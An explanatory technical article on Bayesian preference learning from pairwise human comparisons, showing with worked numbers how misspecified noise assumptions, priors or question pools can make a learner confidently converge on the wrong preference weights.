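# Persistent estimation error in Bayesian preference learning from human feedback

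## What is Bayesian preference learning, and when should it find the right answer?

Bayesian preference learning is a family of statistical methods for inferring what a person wants from their choices. A program, the learner, keeps a probability distribution over possible descriptions of the person's preferences. It repeatedly shows the person two options, records which one they pick, and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the descriptions under which that pick was likely. Thurstone published one of the underlying models of choice in 1927, and Bradley and Terry published another in 1952. Roboticists also took up the approach, and *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied it to autonomous driving.

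The methods exist because people find it far easier to choose between replies than to put numbers on their preferences, such as saying that helpfulness matters to them four times as much as humour.

Robotics is still a common setting. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have a simulated robot arm carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The arm learns from choices between pairs of motions how much the user cares about distance from the laptop, distance from people, height above the table and keeping the cup upright. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), participants answered only six comparisons per task, and the researchers then ran physical robots using the inferred preferences. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, simulate a film recommender that updates its belief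 about a user's tastes after every response. Researchers also use the method to personalise language models. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer how a user weighs up to 29 qualities of a text, and blend specialised models in those proportions. After 100 comparisons each, their simulated users preferred the personal blend to an equal-parts blend in 64% to 92% of decided cases, depending on the task.

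### The model

Suppose an assistant has to learn how much one user values helpfulness relative to humour. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) studies this case with harmlessness as a third attribute, but two are enough to show the mechanism. The assistant writes two replies to a request, and the user picks one. A separate scoring program rates every reply on both attributes, and the learner takes those ratings as given.

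The preference weights w = (w₁, w₂) measure how much the user cares about helpfulness and humour. The utility of a reply, meaning how good it is for this particular user, is the weighted sum of its scores:

utility = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × humour

A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) would give up four points of humour for one point of helpfulness. Only the difference between the two replies' scores matters in a comparison, so the learner subtracts the second reply's scores from the first's to get the feature difference, d. If the first reply scores one point higher on helpfulness and one point lower on humour, d = (1, −1). The first reply's advantage in utility is w·d = w₁ − w₂, which is 0.6 for this user.

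People sometimes pick the reply they value less, through haste or because the two are close. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by turning the advantage into a probability:

P(user picks the first reply) = σ(β w·d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two replies are equally good. The rationality coefficient β controls how steep it is. At β = 0 the user answers at random. If the better reply has an advantage of 0.6, the user picks it 65% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the errors vanish.

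Two arguments lead to the logistic curve. In the standard one, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the user perceives each option's utility with a random disturbance added and picks whichever looks better. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a particular lopsided bell shape), the choice probabilities follow the logistic curve exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula by assuming as little as possible about a person whose choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Neither argument shows that people behave this way. Other link functions, the curves that turn utility differences into choice probabilities, are also in use. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) learns which game-controller vibrations a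 user likes from 40 comparisons, and it assumes normally distributed disturbances, which give the slightly different probit curve.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose the learner considers just two candidate users, one with weights (0.2, 0.8), who mostly wants jokes, and one with weights (0.8, 0.2), who mostly wants help. Before seeing any answers, it gives each a probability of 0.50. These starting probabilities are the prior. The learner assumes β = 1 and shows the pair with feature difference (1, −1). The user picks the first reply, which is more helpful.

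The likelihood of that answer is the probability each candidate gave it beforehand:

- for (0.8, 0.2), w·d = 0.6 and σ(0.6) ≈ 0.646
- for (0.2, 0.8), w·d = −0.6 and σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.354

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The belief in (0.8, 0.2) becomes 0.50 × 0.646 / (0.50 × 0.646 + 0.50 × 0.354) ≈ 0.65. The new distribution, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next question. A second choice of the more helpful reply would raise the belief to 0.77, while a choice of the funnier one would return it to 0.50.

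Real learners spread the prior over a continuum of weights, but the rule is the same. Write yᵢ = +1 when the user picks the first reply of pair i and −1 otherwise. After n answers,

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × σ(y₁β w·d₁) × σ(y₂β w·d₂) × … × σ(yₙβ w·dₙ)

This product has no convenient closed form, so programs approximate it by drawing random samples of w.

Jeon and colleagues point out that, geometrically, an answer from an error-free user cuts the space of weights in two and eliminates one side, which in the example is all weights with w₁ < w₂. With a finite coefficient, the answer only shifts belief towards the favoured side, and the shift is greater for weights that gave the answer a higher probability.

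The evidence from the answers accumulates over many questions. If the user has weights (0.8, 0.2) and β = 1, about 65 answers in 100 favour the more helpful reply and 35 favour the other. Each answer shifts the logarithm of the odds between the two candidates by 0.6 in one direction or the other, with an average shift of about 0.175 per question towards the right candidate. After a hundred questions, the odds are typically around 40 million to one for the right candidate, even though about a third of the answers pointed to the wrong one.

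### Why the noise level and the length of the weights cannot be separated

The choice formula depends on β and w only through their product, so doubling the weights and halving β leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For example, no number of comparisons could distinguish a user with weights (0.8, 0.2) and β = 1 from one with weights (1.6, 0.4) and β = 0.5. A user with strong preferences who answers carelessly can therefore have the same choice probabilities as one with mild preferences who answers carefully.

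Utility has no natural units, which caused a practical problem for Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) in *Agentic-Priors*. When they asked a language model to guess a new user's weights before the user had made any choices, the model had no reference for how large the numbers should be. They instead asked it how much money the traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the answer into weights.

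The usual remedy is to fix the length of the weights by convention. Some learners set the geometric length, √(w₁² + w₂²), to one. Oh and colleagues, like Shen and colleagues, use non-negative weights that sum to one. Rescaling is harmless for the assistant's purposes because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which reply scores highest.

With the length of w fixed, the learner can estimate β. Shen and colleagues estimate it as a temperature, the inverse of β. This is necessary because their scaling keeps w·d between −1 and 1, so with β fixed at 1 the model could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence. Merker and colleagues instead fix the coefficient and allow weight vectors of any length up to one, so a shorter vector represents a noisier user.

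The convention can't recover the lost distinction. Kaufmann and colleagues note that identifying the coefficient requires a calibration task, in which the experimenter already knows what the person is trying to achieve. Without one, estimates of β = 5 for one user and β = 1 for another may mean that the first is more careful, or only that the first has stronger feelings about the subject.

### The conditions for finding the right answer

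A learner is consistent if its posterior closes in on the user's true weights, w*, as answers accumulate. Four conditions together make this happen.

1. **The prior does not rule out the truth.** With a finite list of candidates, prior(w*) > 0. With a continuum, every neighbourhood of w*, however small, needs positive prior probability.
2. **The model of answers is correct.** The user really does pick the first reply with probability σ(β* w*·d), independently from one question to the next, and the learner either has the true coefficient β* or infers it.
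3. **Different weights predict different answers.** If w ≠ w′, some possible question has σ(β w·d) ≠ σ(β w′·d). Fixing the length of the weights secures this when β is known.
4. **The questions are varied enough.** The feature differences must not leave any direction of weight space untouched. In symbols, the average of (v·d)² over the questions is positive for every non-zero vector v.

The first condition is easier to violate than it looks. Weights that are non-negative and sum to one cannot represent a user who dislikes jokes, and no number of answers can restore a possibility that the prior excluded. The second condition is broad. For example, Zhang and colleagues assume that a user's taste in vibrations stays constant for the whole session, and they list fatigue, habituation and context among the factors they do not model.

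For the fourth, suppose the learner must also infer β and asks only questions with feature difference (1, −1). Weights (0.8, 0.2) with β = 1 and weights (0.6, 0.4) with β = 3 both predict a 65% chance that the person chooses the first reply. A question with difference (1, 0), where the replies are equally funny but the first is more helpful, separates them because the predictions are then 69% and 86%. Learning the weights of more attributes requires more varied questions. Shen and colleagues prove that n comparisons of texts with L qualities give information about at most n of the L − 1 directions in weight space. For their 29 qualities, ten comparisons leave at least 18 of the 28 directions with no direct evidence.

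The classic guarantee is Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem, which Miller (2018) sets out in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. If the data come from the model and different parameter values imply different distributions of data, the posterior concentrates on the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. Critics object to this exceptional set, which can be large. For example, a prior that puts all its probability on one weight vector satisfies the theorem but fails for every user with different weights. Miller replies that a prior spread over the whole space shrinks the exceptional set to zero volume, but he concedes that the theorem can't guarantee convergence for any particular value.

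For the Bradley-Terry learner there is no need to settle that dispute, because Shen and colleagues prove a version without exceptions. They assume comparisons drawn independently from one fixed pool of possible questions, feature differences of bounded size, the variety condition above, and a prior that covers all the allowed weights and coefficients. The argument tracks the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a candidate gave to the answer that came. Candidates with a low average loss keep their posterior probability, and the rest lose theirs. As answers accumulate, the average settles down to its expected value. The expected loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and when the model is correct that point is the truth. Outside any small region around it the loss is higher by at least some fixed margin per answer, so the probability left out there shrinks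 exponentially. (The 0.175 in the two-candidate example is such a margin.)

Learning can stall if the pool of questions isn't fixed. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) includes a counterexample to Doob-type results for observations that are independent but not identically distributed. The same can happen to the assistant if the two replies grow more alike with each question, so that question t has feature difference (1/t, −1/t). Every question still distinguishes the two candidate users, and the model is exactly right. But the information per answer falls off like 1/t², so even an endless series of these questions teaches the assistant less than two good ones would. The expected log-odds for the right candidate level off at about 0.29, equivalent to a belief of 0.57.

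### Error that shrinks and error that stays

When the four conditions hold, the remaining error comes from chance variation in a finite set of answers, and it shrinks as answers accumulate. Suppose the learner considers every split (w₁, 1 − w₁), with β known to be 1, and repeatedly asks the (1, −1) question of a user whose true w₁ is 0.8. The typical error in w₁ falls slowly, from about 0.10 after 100 answers to about 0.01 after 10,000, but the posterior represents the remaining uncertainty accurately throughout. Shen and colleagues checked this accuracy by simulating users who followed their model and prior exactly. Their 90% intervals for the weights scaled by the coefficient contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25.

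Poorly chosen questions leave an error that more of the same questions will not remove. The error is at least detectable, because the posterior stays wide in the directions the questions gave no information about.

A wrong model of the user is more dangerous, because the posterior can become just as narrow while converging on weights that are not the user's. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), for example, starts from the observation that real comparisons may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

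## Where does the posterior settle when its model of the user is wrong?

A posterior built on a wrong model usually settles on the weights whose predictions come closest to the user's actual answers. Berk (1966) proved the basic result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. According to White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, Berk and Huber took up the question independently. Huber worked on maximum likelihood, which picks the single parameter value that makes the data most probable.

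### Two hypotheses, both false

Suppose the assistant keeps offering the same kind of choice, and the user picks option A 70% of the time. The learner allows for only two kinds of user, one who picks A 60% of the time and one who picks it 90% of the time. It starts with even odds between them.

Each A multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Each B multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or four. A typical run of 100 answers has 70 As and 30 Bs, which gives

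(2/3)^70 × 4^30 ≈ 540,000

The learner ends up favouring a false hypothesis by about 540,000 to 1. After 200 answers, the typical odds are about 300 billion to 1.

Luck matters in short runs, because swapping a single B for an A divides the odds by six. With 75 As in 100 answers, the odds are only 70 to 1. About one run in 20 has 78 or more As, and the odds then favour 90%. After 1,000 answers, the chance that the odds favour 90% is below one in a million.

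A learner that put two thirds of its belief on the 60% hypothesis and one third on the 90% hypothesis would predict 70%, which is exactly right for this user. But Bayesian updating does not stop at those proportions, and the learner's predictions approach those of the closest single hypothesis. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study an agent with a different updating rule, whose predictions approach the closest mixture of its hypotheses.

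### Why the evidence adds up this way

The same calculation works for any two weight vectors, w and w′. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log [posterior(w) / posterior(w′)] = log [prior(w) / prior(w′)] + Σᵢ log [P(answer i | w) / P(answer i | w′)]

Each answer adds one term to the sum but leaves the prior term unchanged. If the learner draws its questions independently from a fixed pool, the sum divided by n approaches the expected value of a single term, just as it does when the model is correct.

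That expected value depends on how far each weight vector's predictions are from the user's real behaviour. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the user really picks the first option with probability q, and a weight vector predicts p, the divergence is

D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the average extra log-loss from predicting p when the truth is q. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise; Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short proof.

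Write D(w) for the average of this divergence over the pool of questions. Adding and subtracting the logarithm of the real probability in each term of the sum shows that its expected value is D(w′) − D(w). For large n, therefore,

log odds of w over w′ ≈ n × [D(w′) − D(w)]

In the example, the divergence is 0.022 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.154 for the 90% one. The difference of 0.132, multiplied by 100 answers, is 13.2, and e^13.2 is about 540,000.

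As feedback accumulates, the odds against a weight vector grow exponentially if another has a lower divergence D. The posterior therefore concentrates on the weights with the lowest D, called the pseudo-true value. If the model is correct, the user's true weights have a D of zero, the lowest possible value. The posterior concentrates just as firmly when no weights reach zero, because the odds depend only on differences in D.

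The hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence may not be the numerically closest one. If a user picks A 77% of the time, 90% is numerically closer than 60%, but the divergence is 0.071 for 90% and 0.065 for 60%, so the belief still goes to 60%. The 90% hypothesis gives B a probability of only 0.1, so it is penalized heavily every time the user picks B. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces a wider fragility to the same property. The log-loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of an observed event falls to zero, so a few surprising observations can move the pseudo-true value a long way.

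Real learners compare a continuum of weights, so the total probability of the distant ones must shrink to zero, which doesn't follow from each one losing a pairwise comparison. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the total does shrink to zero under two main conditions. The prior must put enough probability close to the pseudo-true value, and the set of alternatives must not be too complex. A Bradley-Terry learner meets both conditions if it has a fixed list of attributes, bounded weights and a prior spread over all the allowed weights.

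Richer models can fail worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted linear regressions that assumed a constant noise level to data whose noise level varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models of ever higher dimension with much larger divergence from the truth. A preference learner that kept adding attributes as answers came in might have the same problem.

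### When the learner allows every weight vector and none fits

In the 60%/90% example, the learner could have recovered if its list had included 70%. The error is harder to fix when the learner considers all possible weights and none of them reproduces the answers.

The user from the previous section has weights (0.8, 0.2) on helpfulness and humour, and the learner considers every split (w₁, 1 − w₁) with β fixed at 1. Half the questions have feature difference (1, −1), and the user answers these as the model predicts, picking the more helpful reply 64.6% of the time. The other half have difference (3, −3). The model predicts 85.8% for these, but the replies are long and the user skims them, so they pick the more helpful one only 75% of the time.

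No value of w₁ matches both rates. Setting the slope of D to zero shows what the learner does instead. At the pseudo-true value, the prediction errors cancel once each is weighted by the size of its feature difference:

1 × (0.646 − 0.598) + 3 × (0.750 − 0.766) ≈ 0

The learner settles on weights of about (0.70, 0.30), and its predictions are wrong for both kinds of question. If one reply were one point more helpful but three points less funny than the alternative, this user would prefer it by 0.2 units of utility. The learner would calculate that it was about 0.2 units worse, so the assistant would send the funnier reply.

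The cancellation condition also shows when a wrong model does no harm. If the user picked the better reply three percentage points less often than predicted on the small contrasts, and one point more often on the large ones, the errors would cancel at w₁ = 0.8, and the pseudo-true value would equal the true one. This cancellation isn't guaranteed, and it depends on which questions the learner asks. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a more dependable example from regression, in which a Bayesian who assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors have another distribution, because the model is wrong only about the scatter around the curve. White concludes more generally that the limit may or may not be right for the particular parameters someone cares about.

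Economists have long argued over whether a pseudo-true value is worth estimating. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) quotes Hansen and Lee's complaint that such values are hard to interpret economically, and asks under what conditions a Bayesian's belief about the true parameter would concentrate on the pseudo-true one. The distinction matters in practice for an assistant because the pseudo-true weights are good for forecasting answers to more questions from the same pool, but the assistant needs the user's real weights to decide what to write.

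### How narrow the posterior becomes, and around what

If the model is correct, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem says that after a large number n of answers, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n. This is why a 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior, also has 95% coverage, meaning that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, the interval would contain the true value about 95% of the time.

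Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extend the theorem to wrong models. The posterior still becomes normal and still narrows like 1/√n, but around an estimate that converges to the pseudo-true value. Its width also stops matching the real scatter of that estimate:

posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹ / n

real covariance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

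V is the matrix of second derivatives of D at the pseudo-true value, and it measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that value. J measures how strongly individual answers pull on the estimate. For the Bradley-Terry model with free weights, an answer's pull is g = β(z − p)d, where z is 1 if the user picks the first option and 0 otherwise. J is the average of g gᵀ, and V is the average of β² p(1 − p) d dᵀ. The matrix V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ is called the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, J = V and the sandwich covariance equals the covariance V⁻¹.

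Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a learner that estimates an average and assumes a variance of 1. The posterior is centred on the right average whatever the real variance, but its intervals can be too narrow or too wide. If the real standard deviation is 3, a nominal 95% interval contains the right average only about 49% of the time, and coverage falls towards zero as the real variance grows. If the data vary less than the learner assumes, the intervals are too wide.

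Something similar can happen in preference learning when answers are not independent. Suppose each question comes up four times and the user repeats their first answer from memory. The learner treats the four answers as independent, so its posterior is half as wide as it should be, and its 95% intervals contain the pseudo-true value about 67% of the time.

For the user who skims, the width is nearly right, within 2% of the sandwich value. Almost all of the trouble comes from the centre. The gap between 0.70 and 0.80 stays fixed while the posterior narrows, so the intervals get worse as answers accumulate:

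| Answers | Posterior standard deviation of w₁ | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | practically zero |

Correcting the width would not help much here. Even an interval with perfect coverage of the pseudo-true value would miss the user's weights. (Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power below one, has the same limitation: Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, recount that a fixed power rescales the posterior's variance in the limit and leaves its mean unchanged.)

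### When two hypotheses are equally wrong

Several hypotheses can tie for the lowest divergence. In Berk's theorem, the posterior concentrates on a set, the asymptotic carrier, which may contain more than one hypothesis. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges to a fixed division of probability among them.

Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, illustrates the problem with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two hypotheses, a 45% or a 55% chance of heads. By symmetry, both hypotheses diverge equally from the truth, so the expected evidence per toss is zero. But the log odds are a sum of random steps, and their typical size grows like √n. After 10,000 tosses, the learner is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis in about four runs out of five, but which one is random and the certainty isn't permanent. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle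 Exercises* (2009) describes a similar learner whose predictions are exactly right before the first observation. Its estimate then swings erratically between two wrong values and is rarely near the correct one.

Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that a reasonable learner should end up undecided between equally wrong hypotheses. In Autzen's example, a learner tries to determine whether a fair coin favours heads or tails, with its prior spread evenly over every possible bias on each side. Its estimate of the coin's rate of heads correctly converges on 50%, but its probability that the coin favours heads doesn't settle at one half. After enough tosses, that probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, a learner could estimate an indifferent user's weights almost perfectly and still be 95% confident that the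 user prefers help to humour.

Exact ties are rare, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) describe their own example as somewhat artificial. Near-ties are a more realistic worry. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, found that when the candidates are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian selection backs one with high confidence and rejects the rest. They suggest this explains the spuriously high probabilities that biologists get when they reconstruct species trees. The user who picks A 77% of the time is such a case. The evidence favours the 60% hypothesis over the 90% one by an average of only 0.007 per answer, and it takes around 13,000 answers for this advantage to outweigh chance. After 1,000 answers, the learner will be more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis, 90%, in about a third of runs.

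A Bradley-Terry learner often has one best-fitting weight vector rather than several that tie. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which the posterior closes in on a single point, and shows that exponential models, the family behind the logistic curve, behave well. The expected loss is bowl-shaped even when the model is wrong, so it has one lowest point if the questions are varied and the allowed weights form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members). Weights that are non-negative and sum to one form such a set, but weights with a geometric length of exactly one do not, because they lie on a circle or a sphere. If β is also fixed, the user answers at random, and the questions point evenly in every direction, then every weight vector on the circle is equally wrong, and the learner grows confident in a direction picked by chance.

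### Other causes of lasting error

Three problems besides a wrong model of how people answer can leave a learner wrong no matter how many answers it receives. They are worth treating separately because they need different repairs.

If the prior excludes the truth, Berk's result still applies, and the belief concentrates on the closest weights that the prior allows. The 60%/90% learner has this problem, which a wider prior would fix. Even if that learner had given the 70% hypothesis a prior probability of only one in a million, the odds would typically have favoured that hypothesis after about 600 answers. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) supports the general point for the problem of estimating an unknown distribution. Within a broad class of models, a prior that does not exclude the truth can cause lasting failure only if it encodes implausibly precise knowledge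 of that truth. Jewson contrasts this with a wrong likelihood, whose effect more data generally cannot remove.

The answers may not distinguish between different weights, as with the length of the weights and the coefficient β. Belot (2013) describes someone trying to work out from a series of tosses both which way a coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The belief about the denomination stays where the prior put it, and correcting it requires a different kind of evidence.

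Finally, the program may lose part of the posterior while approximating it. Suppose it draws 50 candidate values of w₁ at the start and afterwards only reweights them. Neighbouring candidates are about 0.02 apart, but after 10,000 answers an exact posterior like the one for the skimming user is only about 0.005 wide. Nearly all the belief then lands on one candidate, even if it is badly placed, and the program reports near-certainty. Drawing fresh samples near the current best ones fixes this error, whereas for the skimming user it only locates 0.70 more precisely. Approximation error and misspecification can overlap, because statisticians sometimes choose a wrong model to save computing time. For example, Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, mentions replacing a complex web of dependence between observations with dependence between pairs only. More computing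 power will not help a learner that does this unless someone also changes the model.

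## How can a user who never makes a mistake be misread for ever?

A learner that expects mistakes can become certain of the wrong weights when its user makes none. *Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024), an early version of the paper Oh and colleagues published in 2025, proves this with a small constructed example. The learner's model is wrong only in assuming a rationality coefficient of β = 1, when the user's real coefficient, β*, is infinite.

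### The counterexample

The user has weights (0.1, 0.9). If the attributes are helpfulness and humour, as before, this user cares mostly about humour. The pool contains N questions of only two kinds.

- In N − 1 of them the feature difference is (−1, 0). The replies are equally funny, and the second is one point more helpful. The user always picks the second.
- In the remaining one the difference points along (−4, 1), so the first reply is funnier but much less helpful. Oh and colleagues scale this difference to length one, which gives about (−0.97, 0.24). The first reply is better for this user by 0.12, so the user always picks it.

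The learner considers every split (w₁, 1 − w₁) and starts with an even prior. Once it has asked each question once, the total log-loss of a candidate is

loss(w₁) = (N − 1) log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + log(1 + e^(α(5w₁ − 1))), with α = 1/√17 ≈ 0.243

Asking the whole pool again doubles the loss without moving its lowest point, so a learner that draws questions at random for ever heads for the same place. To find it, take the slope:

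slope = −(N − 1) / (1 + e^(w₁)) + 5α / (1 + e^(−α(5w₁ − 1)))

The negative term comes from the common question and pushes w₁ up. For w₁ between 0 and 1, its size is at least 0.269 × (N − 1). The positive term comes from the rare question and never exceeds 0.88. From N = 5 onwards, the negative term is therefore larger in size across the whole range, so the loss falls all the way to w₁ = 1. The learner settles on weights of (1, 0), which give jokes no weight even though the user cares mostly about them.

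The distance between (1, 0) and the true weights is 1.27, and no two weight vectors of this kind can be more than 1.41 apart. With N = 20, a typical run of 100 answers contains 95 to the common question and five to the rare one, and the learner's odds for (1, 0) over the true weights are then about 1.7 trillion to one.

These numbers depend on how the rare question is scaled. At its full length, (−4, 1), it counteracts the other questions more strongly, and the learner's estimate of w₁ is 0.39 when N = 10. The estimate is still exactly 1 when N is 20 or more, and after 100 answers the odds against the true weights are about 925,000 to one.

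The learner ends up at (1, 0) even when the one informative question makes up a fifth of the pool. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the learner almost never seeing that question, although Oh and colleagues make it that rare in their proof by letting N go to infinity.

### Why perfect answers mislead

In the common question, the user chooses between two equally funny replies, one more helpful than the other. A user who never makes a mistake and cares even slightly about helpfulness will pick the more helpful one. The answer is the same whether w₁ is 0.01 or 0.99, so it gives no information about how much the user cares about helpfulness.

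A learner with β = 1 predicts that someone with weights (0.1, 0.9) would pick the more helpful of these two replies 52% of the time, and that someone with weights (1, 0) would pick it 73% of the time. The user picks it every time. Both predictions are too low, but 73% is closer, so each answer counts as further evidence for (1, 0). Because β is fixed, the learner can't raise its estimate of the user's reliability. It also can't scale up the weights, because they must sum to one. It can only fit such consistent answers better by putting more weight on the attribute that separates the replies.

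Mistakes would have helped. A user who often picks the less helpful reply shows how weak the preference is, and the learner depends on that signal. Keeping the pool at N = 20 and the learner's β at 1, and changing only how reliable the user is, gives the following limits:

| User's real coefficient | How often the user picks the less helpful of two equally funny replies | Where the learner's w₁ settles (truth: 0.10) |
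|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.44 |
| 12 | 23% | 1.00 |
| infinite | 0% | 1.00 |

A user who gets nearly a quarter of the common questions wrong is misread just as badly as one who makes no mistakes, provided the learner's assumed error rate is even higher.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem states that, for a learner with a finite assumed coefficient, there is some combination of pool, user and weights for which the error does not go to zero. This doesn't imply that Bayesian updating with a logistic likelihood fails in general, or on the kinds of question a real assistant would ask.

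A learner that assumes the right coefficient avoids this misreading. If the user's coefficient is 1, the first row of the table applies and the learner finds the truth. If the user never errs and the learner assumes so, each answer rules out the weights that contradict it. The rare question rules out every w₁ above 0.2, and the common one rules out only zero, so the belief stays evenly spread between 0 and 0.2. No method could narrow it further with this pool, because all the weights in that range give identical answers. The theorem's conclusion that the error never reaches zero, taken literally, therefore holds here for every learner. The standard update does more damage because it moves the belief out of the range that fits the answers and into the opposite corner.

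Inferring the coefficient β along with the weights, as Shen and colleagues do, also works. In the counterexample, such a learner could explain the regular answers by raising β. With a high enough β, any w₁ between 0 and 0.2 predicts every answer almost perfectly. A w₁ above 0.2 gets the rare question wrong, and raising β makes the user's actual answer to that question even less likely under that w₁.

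Assuming a larger fixed coefficient solves the problem only for some pools of questions. With N = 20, any assumed value above about 17 brings w₁ below 0.2. But at an assumed value of 20, a pool of 35 questions is lopsided enough to push w₁ above 0.2 again. Oh and colleagues conclude that the update should use an infinite coefficient and account for noise separately.

### A formula for the error

The counterexample is extreme, with an infinitely reliable user and a pool of two kinds of question. A milder form of the same distortion appears whenever the assumed coefficient is wrong and the weights have a fixed sum. A short formula describes the distortion when utility differences are small.

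Let c = β*/β, the true coefficient divided by the assumed one. If c is above 1, the learner assumes too much noise, and if c is below 1, too little. Near zero the logistic curve is almost straight, with σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. The user's real choice probability and the learner's prediction then differ by about β(c w* − w)·d / 4. Around one half, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about twice the square of that gap, so

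D(w) ≈ (β²/8) × average of ((w − c w*)·d)²

The standard update therefore looks for the allowed weights closest to c w*, the true weights multiplied by c.

If the length of w is unconstrained, the learner's estimate is w = c w*. This fits perfectly, even for large utility differences, and the wrong coefficient changes only the length of the weights.

If the weights must sum to one, c w* is not allowed, because it sums to c. Suppose there are k attributes, and that the feature differences are uncorrelated and equally spread out. The closest allowed point comes from adding the same amount to every weight until the sum is right:

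w = c w* + (1 − c)/k

The learner multiplies each weight's distance from 1/k by c. Assuming too much noise exaggerates the user's priorities, and assuming too little flattens them towards equal weights. If the user weighs everything equally, the learner estimates the weights correctly whatever noise level it assumes.

A user with weights (0.4, 0.6) would give up 1.5 points of helpfulness for one point of humour. With c = 2, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.5, 1.2 − 0.5) = (0.3, 0.7), so the learner estimates that the user would give up 2.3 points. With c = 0.5, it gives (0.2 + 0.25, 0.3 + 0.25) = (0.45, 0.55), and the estimate is 1.2 points. The approximation is fairly accurate for differences of ordinary size. If each question varies one attribute by one point and the assumed β is 1, the exact values of w₁ are 0.33 for c = 2 and 0.45 for c = 0.5, compared with 0.30 and 0.45 from the formula.

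When the formula gives a negative weight, the learner's estimate of that weight stops at zero. For this user, that happens once c reaches 5, and the resulting estimate of (0, 1) gives helpfulness no weight. The estimate in the counterexample ends at a corner in the same way.

With uncorrelated, equally spread differences the order of the attributes is safe, but unequal spreads can reverse it. In general the estimate is

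w = c w* + (1 − c) m

where m is the set of weights, summing to one, under which the two replies in a pair typically differ least in utility. If helpfulness scores vary twice as much as humour scores, m is (0.2, 0.8). The user with weights (0.4, 0.6) then comes out at c = 2 as (0.8 − 0.2, 1.2 − 0.8) = (0.6, 0.4). (The exact figure, if half the questions differ by two points of helpfulness and half by one point of humour, is about 0.56.) The learner has the user's priorities the wrong way round. It needs larger utility differences to explain such reliable answers, and it finds them in whichever attribute varies most.

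Shen and colleagues standardise every score to the same spread before comparing texts. This removes much of this effect, but correlated attributes can still shift m.

The convention for the size of the weights therefore affects the estimate when the coefficient is fixed at the wrong value, though it is harmless when the learner also estimates the coefficient. Fixing the geometric length of the weights does less damage than fixing their sum. If the differences are uncorrelated and equally spread, the nearest point to c w* on a circle of radius one is w*, so the error vanishes. It returns if the spreads are unequal. When helpfulness again varies twice as much and c = 2, a user with weights (0.6, 0.8) is estimated to have weights of about (0.82, 0.57). Merker and colleagues allow any length up to one, which can accommodate a user who is noisier than expected, but not a more reliable user whose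 weights already have length one, because the estimate cannot be any longer.

### When the whole curve is wrong

Real people may not follow a logistic curve with any coefficient. They may sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, or respond to large differences less than the curve predicts. But for one class of questions, assuming the wrong link function does not distort the estimated direction of the weights, as long as their length is not fixed.

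Suppose the user picks the first reply with probability g(w*·d), where g is some increasing curve that the learner doesn't know. The learner fits the logistic curve anyway. As with the user who skims, it settles where the weighted prediction errors cancel:

average of g(w*·d) d = average of σ(β w·d) d

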